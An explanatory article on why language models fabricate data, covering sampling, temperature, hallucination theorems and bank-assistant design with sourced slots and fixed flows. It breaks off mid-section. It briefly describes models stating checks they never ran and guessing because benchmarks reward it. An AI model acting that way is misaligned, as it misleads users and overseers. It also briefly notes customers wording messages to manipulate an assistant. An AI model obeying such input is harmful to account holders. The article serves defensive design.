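# Guaranteeing that language model outputs contain no fabricated data

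## What fabrication is and what a guarantee against it could mean

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a question or an instruction and produces words that are likely to follow. Such models run chatbots, document assistants and many customer-service tools, and their output reads fluently whether or not it is true. A system fabricates when it presents as fact or data something that no source supplied, such as an invented figure, quotation, reference or tool result. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* recounts a well-known early case that reached a federal judge in 2023. A New York lawyer had used ChatGPT to draft a brief that relied on more than six nonexistent past cases, and the judge fined the firm $5,000.

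Researchers more often use the broader term "hallucination". The MIT lecture notes *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026) define it as any false information that a language model outputs. This includes mistakes that the model learned from its training text rather than invented.

Ordinary software rarely fabricates data. A payroll program prints a salary that its code fetched from a database, and an auditor can trace the figure back to that database. Companies that put a language model inside a product would like to say that everything the product displays can be traced in the same way. The extent to which they can say this depends on how the model generates text.

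### How a language model produces text

The model works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Kalai and colleagues describe a basic chatbot as this next-word predictor applied repeatedly. Later training changes the probabilities so that the model follows instructions and holds a conversation, but the software still generates text through the same loop.

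In an example from *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026), a model completes a sentence about interest rates that begins "The Bank of Canada is expected to". For the next word, it assigns a probability of 0.6 to "raise", 0.3 to "cut" and 0.1 to "hold". It then picks a word at random according to these probabilities, so it writes "raise" six times in ten on average.

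Nothing in that procedure consults the Bank of Canada, or a news service, or a stored table of facts. What the model retains from training sits in numerical parameters that shape the probabilities, and the same arithmetic yields a true continuation or a false one. A date or an account number is a run of tokens like any other. If the training text repeated a fact often, the right tokens will usually have most of the probability. If it did not, something of the right form tends to come out anyway. Kalai and colleagues report that the model Claude Sonnet 4, when asked what "PGGB" stands for, offered among other things a "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which does not exist. They also point out that for any birthday there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, all equally well formed. (There are proofs that models trained in this way must make some such errors.)

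Many products now let the model search the web or query a database. The results are added to the text the model continues from, which often helps a great deal because it makes the right tokens more likely. But this does not check the finished sentence against the results, so developers have to build that check separately.

### Why temperature zero makes output repeatable but no truer

Since the procedure contains a random draw, an obvious remedy is to remove the randomness. The setting for this is the temperature, τ. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) gives the formula. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

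pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

A low τ stretches the differences between scores, so the leading token takes a larger share of the probability. If the Bank of Canada probabilities above hold at a temperature of 1, then at 0.5 "raise" goes from 60% to about 78% and "hold" falls to about 2%. At zero the software takes the top token, so the answer is always "raise". If the bank is about to cut rates, the model is wrong seven times in ten at temperature 1 and every time at zero.

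Model makers' documentation can suggest otherwise. Cohere's *Temperature* page recommends low settings for tasks with a correct answer and adds that a temperature of zero always gives the same output. Even the claim about identical output is false on most hosted services. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to server load. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives slightly different scores and occasionally a different token. Some newer models do not offer the control at all. Claude 5 Sonnet, for example, ignores any temperature a developer sets, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

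The evidence on truth matters more to a builder. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked five open models 22,267 factual questions at temperature zero. Versions trained to follow instructions gave a wrong answer with an average token probability of at least 0.95 on 2.5% to 9.3% of the questions. When the researchers asked those questions ten more times with randomness turned back on, the models kept giving the same wrong answer in 68% of cases, so an unlucky draw cannot explain those errors.

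Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open models on questions about supplied documents, including trap questions about people, things or details that the documents did not contain. Temperature zero gave the least fabrication in 42 of the 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, and a higher temperature did better in the other 48. Both studies used open models, and Huang and colleagues used small ones, so the error rates are a poor guide to the strongest commercial systems, although the arithmetic of sampling is the same in those systems.

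### Four failures under one name

The research vocabulary doesn't help much in working out what went wrong. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) defines "extrinsic" hallucination as adding something that the source document cannot confirm, while *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) defines it as content with no grounding in the training data. Two products could therefore report the same "extrinsic hallucination rate" and have measured different things. It is more practical to ask where the error arose between the source and the output.

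Fabrication proper is stating a detail that has no source. *HAD* (2025) has a category for names, concepts and objects with no basis in the real world, and the New York court cases fit it. An unsupported detail may happen to be true, since models retain a great deal of correct information, but it still counts as fabrication because nobody can trace it and the reader cannot tell it from a false one.

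In misreporting, by contrast, the source was available and the output departed from it. *The Map of Misbelief* gives an example in which the supplied document gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model answers 1998, which is the correct year but not the one in the document. This is a serious fault in a tool that summarises contracts or patient files, however accurate the model's general knowledge is.

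If the model had answered 2001, it would have faithfully repeated a false source. Usually, though, this kind of error comes from data that was once correct and is now out of date. Pesaranghader and Li describe a model that gives the Bank of Canada's policy rate as 4.25% when the latest figure is 5.00%. Controls on fabrication will not catch an outdated figure that does appear in an old document, so the operator has to keep the sources current.

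Lastly, a system can reason wrongly from true data. It may add up the right invoices incorrectly, or wrongly claim that one real event caused another.

A model that rarely fails in one of these ways may fail often in another, so a buyer learns little about fabrication from an accuracy score alone. In Roig's tests, Llama 3.1 70B answered about 90% of questions correctly when the fact was in a single document, but invented an answer to 53% of the trap questions. Qwen3 14B scored 83% on single documents but 44% when it had to count, total or compare across several, although Roig notes that the second figure doesn't separate arithmetic errors from overlooked documents.

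### An invented case: the bank assistant

In this made-up example, a customer asks a bank's chatbot, "What's my balance, and what is this £15 charge?" Program code identifies the customer from the login, looks up the balance in the bank's ledger, and puts the figure, £412.60, in a fixed slot at the top of the reply. A language model writes the explanation underneath, "The £15 is an unarranged overdraft fee. We refund it if you clear the overdraft within 24 hours." The bank does charge this fee, but it has no refund rule.

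The balance reached the screen without any token sampling, through control flow, the ordinary code that decides which step runs next and moves data between steps. The refund rule was in generated text, which the model composed. The customer sees both in the same typeface. If the bank advertises that its assistant takes account data straight from the ledger, the advertisement is true but does not apply to the refund rule.

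A small change can move data from one side to the other. Suppose a developer finds the reply stiff, passes the £412.60 to the model and asks it to write the whole message in a friendly tone. The ledger query hasn't changed, but the model now generates the figure that appears on the screen. It will nearly always be £412.60, but the bank has a weaker guarantee of that than it did before the change.

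The other failures could appear in the same window. The model might report the two-day grace period in the bank's tariff as three days (misreporting), quote a tariff that the bank withdrew last month (a false source), or wrongly blame the fee on a card payment made the same day (bad reasoning). Code can also repeat a false source. If the ledger is wrong, the slot will show the wrong balance.

*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes hospital software with much the same division of labour. It warns staff when a cardiac intensive-care patient may deteriorate. Three machine-learning models jointly produce a risk score, and the software lists the measurements that influenced it most. A language model turns the score and measurements into a three-sentence alert. A filter rejects any alert containing a number that cannot be traced to the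 supplied values, and code fills in a fixed template instead. Boulanger writes that the filter "bounds fabrication but not misinterpretation".

In a constructed test case, the template named the two largest influences on a high score without regard to direction, so it listed a blood-pressure measure as a main reason for the score when that measure had lowered it. The model's version picked the right influences. Every number in the template was genuine, but its explanation was wrong. Control flow can determine where a value came from, but the sentence around the value has to be checked separately. Clinicians have not yet evaluated the alerts, so the system is an example of a design, not evidence that the design works at the bedside.

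### What kind of assurance is on offer

A guarantee by construction holds because the system has no way to produce the excluded output. The bank's original balance slot has this kind of guarantee because the model never writes the figure. An invented balance could appear only if someone changed the program. Such a guarantee can still be useless, since, as Kalai and colleagues observe, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates. It is therefore worth checking how much a system with a perfect record still answers.

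Builders can instead let the model write, then check the text before displaying it. The assurance then covers only what the check examines. Boulanger's filter looks at numbers, so it would pass a drug that no source mentions as long as the alert gave no dose. Checks can also reject text they should pass. The first version of that filter would have rejected both of Boulanger's sample texts, one of them because it read the digits in a patient's reference code as clinical values. In the bank's case, a program could easily confirm that £15 appears in the ledger. Checking the refund sentence is much harder because it means comparing the sentence's meaning with the tariff, and builders often use another model to do it.

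A statistical guarantee is a proven limit on how often an error occurs, valid under stated assumptions, typically that future questions resemble the ones used for testing. A measured error rate alone is not a guarantee. At its best settings, the model GLM 4.6 fabricated answers to 7% of Roig's trap questions when the documents were 32,000 tokens long, and to 70% at 200,000 tokens. A supplier who had promised 7% would have been wrong by a factor of ten once customers uploaded the longer documents. Even a valid limit of, say, one faulty explanation in 200 would not rule out an error in the refund explanation a customer reads today.

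The remaining kind of guarantee is a bare promise, which nothing in the system enforces. Examples are a supplier's statement that its product does not hallucinate and a line in the prompt telling the model never to invent data. The instruction is more text for the model to continue from, and it shifts the probabilities of different outputs, often usefully. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, planted false medical details in prompts and found that a cautionary instruction cut the hallucination rate from 66% to 44%, on models that are now old. Huang and colleagues tested five measures applied at answering time, including defensive prompting, and none removed more than about 8% of the confident errors without losing too many correct answers.

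A model's own assurance that a figure is correct does not guarantee that it is. The model generates a sentence such as "I have checked this figure against your account" by the same sampling process as the figure itself, and unless the program's logs show a lookup, there may not have been one. Models' confidence ratings are still useful for deciding what a person should review, since Pesaranghader and Li report that models asked for such ratings can often predict their own correctness better than chance.

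### Three questions to ask of any guarantee

Most products will mix all of these, so it helps to identify which outputs a promise covers before settling its wording. "No fabricated account data" might cover only the balance, every figure in the reply, or every statement about the account, including the one about refunds. The bank could promise the first by construction, but it would need a check for the second and could perhaps offer only a statistical limit for the third.

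A guarantee must also specify which sources the output will be checked against. A verified source is a document, database or service that the operator has accepted as authoritative for a given kind of data, such as the ledger for balances or the current tariff for fees. A guarantee that output is "based on trusted information" names no source, so there is nothing to compare the output with. The model's training data does not qualify, because no one at the bank has accepted it as the authority on overdraft fees, and no one could point to the passage a sentence came from.

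When a value is missing, for example because the ledger does not respond, a system that fails closed shows "balance not available" and stops there. A carelessly designed system instead passes an empty field to the model, which then has to complete a text that calls for a sum of money without having one to copy. Roig's trap questions put models in roughly that position, and the median model, at its best settings, made something up about one time in four.

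## Why a language model by itself cannot carry the guarantee

A language model that composes text by random draw cannot guarantee that the text contains no falsehoods. The formula that turns the model's scores into probabilities uses an exponential, which is never zero, so every token keeps some probability at every step, and so does every false sentence. Software can discard the least likely tokens before the draw, but it chooses them by score, and a false date can have a high score. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, start from the same observation, add that falsehoods would be rare if their probability were small enough, and try to find how small it can be.

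Their answer is a lower limit that depends on how many facts the training text mentions only once. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). A separate argument from the theory of computation reaches a broader conclusion from quite different assumptions.

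### Telling valid statements from errors

The statistical proof concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a developer adjusts the model to predict a very large body of text as well as possible. The resulting model is called a base model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compare generating text with the easier task of deciding whether a finished statement is valid.

Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for the number of texts in each. Now make up a test. Half of its items come from the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and the other half are errors picked at random from E. A base model can take this test without further training, because it assigns a probability to every text. Count it as marking a text "valid" if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise. Let err_iiv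 (for "is it valid") be the share of items it marks wrongly, and err the share of errors in the text it generates. Then for any base model

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The formula comes from comparing how often a false text appears in the test and in the model's own output. The errors share half of the test equally, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. The model wrongly marks a false text as valid when its probability of generating that text is above the cut-off of 1/|E|. Each such text therefore adds more than twice its share of the test to the errors in generation.

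Suppose instead that some valid texts fall below the cut-off and make up a tenth of the training text. If a model's output matches the training text overall, about a tenth of its output will also fall below the cut-off. Each valid text there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they can make up very little of that tenth, at most |V|/|E|, and the rest must be errors.

The remaining term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the cut-off and the share of the training text that they make up. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, the agreement between a model's probabilities and what happens. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%.

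Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. It minimises the average of −log p(x) over the training text, where p(x) is the probability the model gives to text x. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues show that δ equals the size of the slope of this average when all the probabilities above the cut-off are scaled by the same factor. If the slope were not zero, a small rescaling would lower the average, so a model that has settled at a minimum has a δ near zero. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, now an old model, fit this. Its probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after the later stages of training.

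The formula's minimum error rate depends on what the model can learn to recognise. Correct spelling follows patterns, so err_iiv is close to zero and so is the minimum. Some errors come from a weak model and go away with a better one. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found one. But if a birthday is missing from the training text, no pattern in that text points to it. A model can judge whether such a fact is correct no better than a coin toss, so err_iiv is about one half and the formula puts the error rate near 100%.

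### Facts that appear only once

How often a model faces such a question depends on how much the training text leaves out. Missing facts can't be counted directly, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the facts that appear only once to estimate how much is missing. If we remove a random statement from the text and it was the only mention of its fact, the remaining text no longer contains that fact. The share of statements that are sole mentions is therefore a good estimate of the probability that the next statement from the same source will state a new fact. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass.

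Kalai, Nachum and colleagues call the share of statements that appear only once the singleton rate, sr. If a text contains 100 statements of birthdays, and 80 repeat a few famous dates while the other 20 each give a date found nowhere else, sr is 0.2.

Their theorem applies to a deliberately simple world. Each question has one right answer, which chance determined independently of all the others, so that one person's birthday gives no hint of another's. The training text contains no false answers, though it may contain "I don't know". New questions come from the same distribution as the questions in training. With N training examples and at least |E_c| wrong answers to each question, any learning method whatever produces a model for which, with a probability of at least 99%,

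err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The 2 stands for the two valid replies to each question, the right answer and "I don't know". The key step in the proof, which the supplement to the *Nature* version sets out in full, is that training cannot depend on an answer that was not in the data. The missing birthdays can therefore be treated as if they were drawn after training finished. The model's probabilities separate right dates from wrong ones no better than chance, which gives an error rate of one half on the missing birthdays, and the doubling in the earlier formula turns that half into the whole of the missing share.

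A birthday has 364 possible wrong dates, so the term 2/364 subtracts about 0.005. If sr is 0.2 and δ is zero, then with a million training examples the term containing N is about 0.118, and the model must give a wrong date in at least 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.118, or about 0.08, of its replies. With 100 million examples, that term shrinks to about 0.015 and the minimum error rate rises to about 0.18. With 100,000 examples, the result is negative, so the theorem does not rule out any error rate.

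The limit rises with N because chance has less effect in a larger sample, not because extra data makes a model worse. The calculation holds sr at 20%, though in practice more text might repeat some of the facts that had appeared only once. For very large N, the formula approaches 20%, which gives the common summary that a model will invent at least 20% of birthdays if 20% appear only once. The limit cannot go much higher, because the same theorem describes a calibrated method that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses the others at random, and with 100 million examples its error rate is at most about 0.20.

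Kalai and Vempala had proved the earlier version for statements that don't answer a question, such as a post about who ate which sandwich where last Tuesday. If half of such posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the ones it writes. They add that their result does not explain errors in arithmetic, because rules settle whether 572 is less than 120,523. It also does not explain invented books and articles, because most real publications appear in many reference lists. By the same reasoning, the invented court cases in the New York brief may have had another cause. For publications, Kalai and Vempala suggest that the cause is limited capacity, because a model has to store titles along with everything else it learns.

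So a builder has little reason to trust a model on a fact just because the fact is well known. The theorem gives a minimum error rate for rare facts but no maximum for common ones. It also assumes a simpler world than the real one, where facts overlap and a document contains many of them. False statements in the training text would probably raise the error rate, but Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that other real-world complications could lower it.

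### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

Developers train a base model further before they release it, and the theorem does not rule out teaching it to say "I don't know" about every birthday it has not learned. Its output would then differ from the training text, so δ would be large and the limit would no longer constrain the model. The *Nature* version states that finished models should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

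Finished models still guess, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues attribute this largely to how the industry scores them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for admitting ignorance. A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. They prove that under such scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

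A review of ten widely used tests found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies on a scale, and its instructions may still rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains some made-up content. Several of the other tests also use a language model as grader, which may sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as right.

Models with similar accuracy scores can differ greatly in how often they give wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than the company's GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong, according to the *Nature* version, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

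The same incentive works against safeguards. In an experiment for the *Nature* version, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered the SimpleQA questions twice and withheld the answer if the two attempts disagreed. This reduced the errors of all four models, but it reduced their accuracy as well, so a developer who judged the safeguard by accuracy would have dropped it. (When each question stated the credit for abstaining, the safeguard came out ahead.)

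Web search helps with many questions but doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores at least as well as an abstention when the search finds nothing. The argument explains why guessing would persist, and the SimpleQA results are consistent with it. But neither establishes how much of the guessing in a given product comes from test scores, and developers can select models by other measures.

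### Giving up calibration is not enough

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that even if miscalibration lowers the limit, training a model away from the statistics of its training text is not enough to escape it. They study a simpler property, the innovation rate, which is the probability that a model produces a statement that was not in its training data.

They make two assumptions, both taken from Kalai and Vempala. The first is that true statements are rare, with at most K facts among the enormous number of possible statements. The second is that the training data doesn't indicate which other statements are true, so every statement outside it is equally likely to be true.

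The proof is short. Let |U| be the number of statements that are not in the training data, and let q be the probability that any given one of them is true. The expected number of true statements among them is q·|U|, which cannot exceed K, so q is at most K/|U|. Any unseen statement the model produces is therefore false with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, whether or not the model is calibrated. This probability is close to 1 when facts are rare.

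A further result is that if unseen statements outnumber facts by ten thousand to one, then with 99% probability, at least 99% of the model's new statements are false. The model cannot avoid this by changing how it guesses. Most unseen statements are false, so a model that spreads its output over many of them will produce mostly false ones, and a model that keeps to a few has no basis for picking the true ones.

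The limit that Das and Srivastava prove does not depend on the amount of training text. On these two assumptions alone, Kalai and Vempala could prove only a limit that weakens as the text grows and eventually disappears, and they needed a third assumption to prevent this. This left open whether enough text would solve the problem. More text may make a model go beyond its training data less often, but when it does, it is still almost always wrong.

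This argument assumes that the training data gives no clue to which unseen statements are true. But a model that has learned to compare numbers will correctly state that 17 is less than 124,398, even if nobody has ever written that down. Many facts are harder to infer from the data than arithmetic but easier than birthdays. If some unseen statements are up to r times as likely to be true as the average one, the allowance K/|U| in the theorem grows to rK/|U|, so the result weakens as the clues improve. Taken literally, the definition also counts a reworded fact as a new statement.

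The experiments add little evidence about modern systems. Das and Srivastava trained n-gram models, an older technique that predicts each word from the few words before it, on 2,350 customer reviews. A person and four language models judged whether the generated sentences could pass as reviews. The share that could not pass closely tracked the innovation rate. But judging whether a sentence could pass as a review is very different from checking whether a bank has a refund rule, and Das and Srivastava leave open whether the relation holds for current models.

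### The argument from computability

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) reaches its conclusion without using probabilities. It treats a language model as a computable function, here meaning a program that accepts any string of text and always finishes with an output. Another function, f, represents the truth and gives exactly one correct output for each input. The paper defines a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

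Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Begin by listing all the models in some class, with each stage of each model's training as a separate entry. Such a list exists for all programs whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input, and current models fall in that class. Then list all possible questions and enter every model's answer in a table. The truth comes last. The correct answer to question 1 is something other than what model 1 answers, the correct answer to question 2 is something other than what model 2 answers, and so on. A made-up corner of the table, with yes-or-no questions, could look like this:

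| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Truth, as constructed | no | no | yes |

However long the list, every model is wrong about the question that shares its number. To obtain infinitely many errors, Xu and colleagues make the correct answer to each question differ from the answers of all the models listed up to that point, so model 3 gets question 3 and every later question wrong. A single model is a list with one entry, so for every computable model there is some set of correct answers on which it fails infinitely often. The same is true of a model that checks its own answers and of several models that vote, because each of these systems is also a computable function.

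*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the proof and concludes that every model, however large or well trained, will hallucinate on some queries. It acknowledges that the proof assumes a truth defined outside the list of models. This is a considerable assumption, because the proof builds the truth in the table from the models' answers in order to contradict them, without reference to facts such as birthdays or overdraft fees. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one, but a bank's assistant only needs to answer questions about the bank correctly.

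Another version of the argument uses a truth that does not depend on any model. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) considers whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever, a question Turing proved no method can settle for all programs. A language model must therefore guess or refuse in infinitely many cases, and the paper treats both as leading to hallucination. For a builder the two are very different, because a model that refuses to answer has not made anything up.

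Neither version implies anything about how often errors occur. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove a slightly stronger form of the theorem, in which one set of correct answers makes every model fail, and show that it is compatible with an error rate arbitrarily close to zero. Infinitely many questions can together make up a tiny share of those asked. Suppose that half of all questions asked are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three words long, and so on. A model that fails on every question of more than twenty words gets infinitely many possible questions wrong, but only about one in a million of those asked.

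The proof by Suzuki and colleagues uses a program that stores pairs of questions and answers and returns an empty reply to any other question. If all the stored answers are acceptable and new questions come from the same source as the stored ones, enough pairs will bring the probability of an unfamiliar question below any chosen level. The number of pairs needed grows exponentially with the length of the questions, so nobody could build such a program for ordinary conversation. Suzuki and colleagues offer it only as a tool for the proof.

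The result is therefore not evidence that real models rarely make errors. But it means that the diagonal argument cannot explain why a real model makes errors often, and that the cause must lie in the model's data or algorithms, including limits on computing time. The result is also compatible with the singleton limit, because as the program memorises more pairs from a fixed source, fewer facts remain unseen and the singleton rate falls.

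### Whether fabrication is inevitable

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. As a counterexample, they describe a system made of a database and a calculator. It answers a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, works out well-formed sums such as 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database entries are correct, it never states a falsehood.

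None of the three proofs rules out the counterexample. Its output looks nothing like ordinary text, so δ is large and the statistical limit does not constrain it. The database part produces only statements that are on record. The calculator produces sums that nobody has stored, but fixed rules determine them, so the assumption that the data gives no clue to them fails. The diagonal argument still formally applies, because Xu and colleagues hold that any system that answers even one question beyond its training data will hallucinate in some formal world. For the calculator, that would be a world in which 3 + 8 is not 11, which builders can ignore. Xu and colleagues also grant that a model may refuse any number of questions.

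OpenAI's reply is therefore correct, but it shows only that some system avoids fabrication, and that system is hardly what people mean by a chatbot. Bowen Xu (2025) develops this point in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*. He rejects the diagonal argument because inputs in practice have a limited length, so there are only finitely many of them, and because "I don't know" should not count as a wrong answer. But he argues that an intelligent system has to handle tasks that nobody specified in advance, in a future that may differ from the past. To do this it must go beyond its data, and no finite experience can guarantee that it will do so correctly. A second model that looks for errors has the same weakness, because it too will meet cases unlike those in its training.

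Bowen Xu adds that nobody wants a machine that knows that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself, yet replies "I don't know" when asked for 1 × 2. That is a fair objection to a bare database, but the calculator already solves this problem for arithmetic. The disagreement is mostly about what the system is for. Xu's example of an open world is an AI exploring an unfamiliar planet, whereas a bank that wants an assistant to explain its fees has a complete list of them and can decide in advance which questions the assistant will answer.

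### What a builder has to give up

None of these theorems sets a minimum or maximum rate of fabrication for a finished chatbot trained to abstain and supplied with documents, and a guarantee needs a maximum. The singleton limit comes closest to a usable number, but it applies to base models, and few builders could calculate it because the companies that sell models rarely release their training data.

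A builder can avoid the proofs' conclusions only by breaking one of their assumptions. Teaching the model to abstain gives up calibration and makes the model withhold some answers, including some that would have been right. How well abstaining works also depends on how well the model can tell what it has learned from what it has not. If a model declines 90% of questions about birthdays missing from its data, nearly every date it gives for the other 10% is still invented.

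Supplying documents along with the question removes the proof that the model must fail, but does not prove that it will succeed. Kalai and Vempala find no clear statistical reason why a model must misstate a document it has been given, since anyone who can compare the output with the document can filter out the mistakes. Xu and colleagues exclude models with access to outside knowledge from their theorem, though they consider it an open question how well this remedy works at scale. Das and Srivastava are more cautious. They treat the documents as an addition to the training data and point out that the combined system may still produce statements found in neither.

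The database and calculator succeed because every answer either comes from a record or follows from a fixed rule. A builder who wants the same assurance has to stop using the model as a source of facts, and so loses one of a chatbot's main attractions, which is that it will answer almost any question. The bank's assistant would have to take its answer about refunds from the tariff or say that it has no refund rule on record, even when the model's unaided answer would have been right.

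## Designing the program so that data comes only from sources

To stop relying on the model for facts, a builder can begin by listing every value the user will see. Each value needs a verified source, code that fetches it, and a fixed place in the reply where the code inserts it. The model then only has to work out what the user is asking for.

For the bank assistant, part of the list might look like this:

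| What the customer sees | Source | What the code does | If there is no value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance, £412.60 | Ledger | Reads it for the logged-in customer | Shows "balance not available" |
| Charge, £15 | Ledger | Reads the amount and the fee code | Shows "charge not found" |
| Name of the fee | Current tariff | Looks up the fee code | Shows the code alone |
| Grace period, two days | Current tariff | Looks up the fee code | Links to the tariff |
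| Refund rule | None | Shows a sentence that staff wrote | Not applicable |

The list should include facts stated in sentences as well as figures. The invented refund rule reached the customer because nobody had decided where a statement about refunds should come from. If a fact has no source, an employee can write the reply in advance. A calculated value, such as a year's total fees, needs a formula as well as a source, and code should do the calculation. The program should take the customer's identity from the login and never from the model, or someone might use a cleverly worded message to open another customer's account.

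Designs differ in how much the model decides when interpreting a request. More freedom lets the system answer more kinds of questions but also allows more mistakes.

### Predefined flows and human-written replies

In the strictest design, the model chooses from a menu and people write all the replies. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes CALM, a version of this design sold by the chatbot software company Rasa. A developer describes each task as a flow, a short list of steps. In the flow for sending money, the program asks for a recipient and an amount, then starts the transfer. The recipient and the amount are "slots", named blanks that the conversation has to fill, and the developer writes the question for each one.

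When a customer types "I want to transfer $55 to John", the model writes three commands: StartFlow(transfer_money), SetSlot(recipient, John) and SetSlot(amount, 55). Code checks the commands, fills the slots and runs the flow. The model can write only seven kinds of command, including ones that cancel a flow, pass the customer to a human or ask which of several flows the customer meant. If a step needs the account balance, code requests it from the bank's systems.

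Rasa's *Put Next-Gen AI Assistants in Production Today with CALM* (2023) promises "zero hallucination" on the grounds that, by default, the assistant sends customers only replies that people wrote in advance. Google Cloud's *Generative versus deterministic* describes a similar option in the company's chatbot software that lets the developer control every reply once the system has established what the customer wants.

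The guarantee is sound for the wording of replies and for values that code fetches, but weaker for values that the model puts into slots. In a test conversation published by Bocklisch and colleagues, a customer changes a transfer from $100 to $110, and the assistant asks for confirmation of $110 to John. A person wrote the wording of that question, but the model supplied the amount, so if the model had written 101 instead of 110, the question would have shown $101.

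Code can catch many such errors by checking that the amount appears in the customer's message and that John is a saved contact. But some answers need interpretation. When the assistant asks whether the customer is travelling in economy class and the customer replies "sadly", the model has to set the slot to true, even though the customer never used that word. The remaining safeguard is to ask the customer to confirm.

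Bocklisch and colleagues built a bank assistant in this way with GPT-4, and it passed 68 of 71 test conversations (96%). An assistant built with the older method of sorting each message into a fixed category passed 34. The developers used the same conversations as a guide while building both assistants, and the tests did not cover different ways of phrasing a request. The 96% is therefore not an estimate of accuracy with real customers.

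The only cost comparison comes from Rasa itself. In its *Cut AI Assistant Costs by 77.8% with Business Logic-Enhanced LLMs* (2024), also based on GPT-4, CALM cost $0.04 and took 2.08 seconds per customer message. An assistant in which the model also managed the task cost $0.10 and took 7.4 seconds. It also made an error with dates, offering a hotel stay from April 22 to April 20. Prices have changed since, but a model that only writes a few short commands should still be cheaper to run.

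Predefined flows suit a business that has firm rules for a known list of tasks, such as transfers, replacement cards and changes of address. Customers who ask for anything else get a refusal or are passed to a human.

### What rephrasing does to the zero-hallucination claim

Fixed replies can sound stiff, so Rasa offers an optional component that uses a language model to rephrase the human-written reply, based on the conversation so far, before sending it to the customer. In an example from Bocklisch and colleagues, a customer wants to add a partner to a credit card. The written reply is a general apology that the assistant can't help, and the model changes it to a statement that the assistant cannot add users to the card. This is more helpful, but it is generated text, and Bocklisch and colleagues acknowledge that it may not preserve the original's exact meaning.

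Rasa's own documentation, *Contextual Response Rephraser*, lists hallucination among the risks. It recommends a low temperature, which makes large changes of meaning less likely but still possible. The prompt also includes the customer's message, so a customer could try to make the assistant say something the bank never intended. There is also a known fault: after the assistant has answered a question by searching documents, the component may replace the standard offer of further help with a reworded copy of the previous answer.

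Rasa also tried smaller models for rephrasing in *Smaller LLMs, Smarter Costs* (2025). They tended to elaborate too much, which sometimes shifted the meaning, especially in long conversations with many factual details. Rasa advises developers to limit rephrasing to places that need it, such as small talk.

Anyone judging a claim of zero hallucination should therefore ask how the assistant is configured. Rephrasing is off until a developer sets it up. It then applies to the replies the developer has marked and to CALM's built-in replies, unless the developer overrides those, so a developer who wanted to soften one message may have let the model rewrite others. Rephrased replies lose their guarantee by construction, as do answers that a model composes from searched documents, which both Rasa and Google offer as an option.

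### Steps fixed in code, with the model inside some of them

Some tasks need judgement partway through, for example to interpret an error log, and a menu of commands is too limited for that. Code can still set the order of the steps and call the model only in certain steps. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) calls such a program a blueprint.

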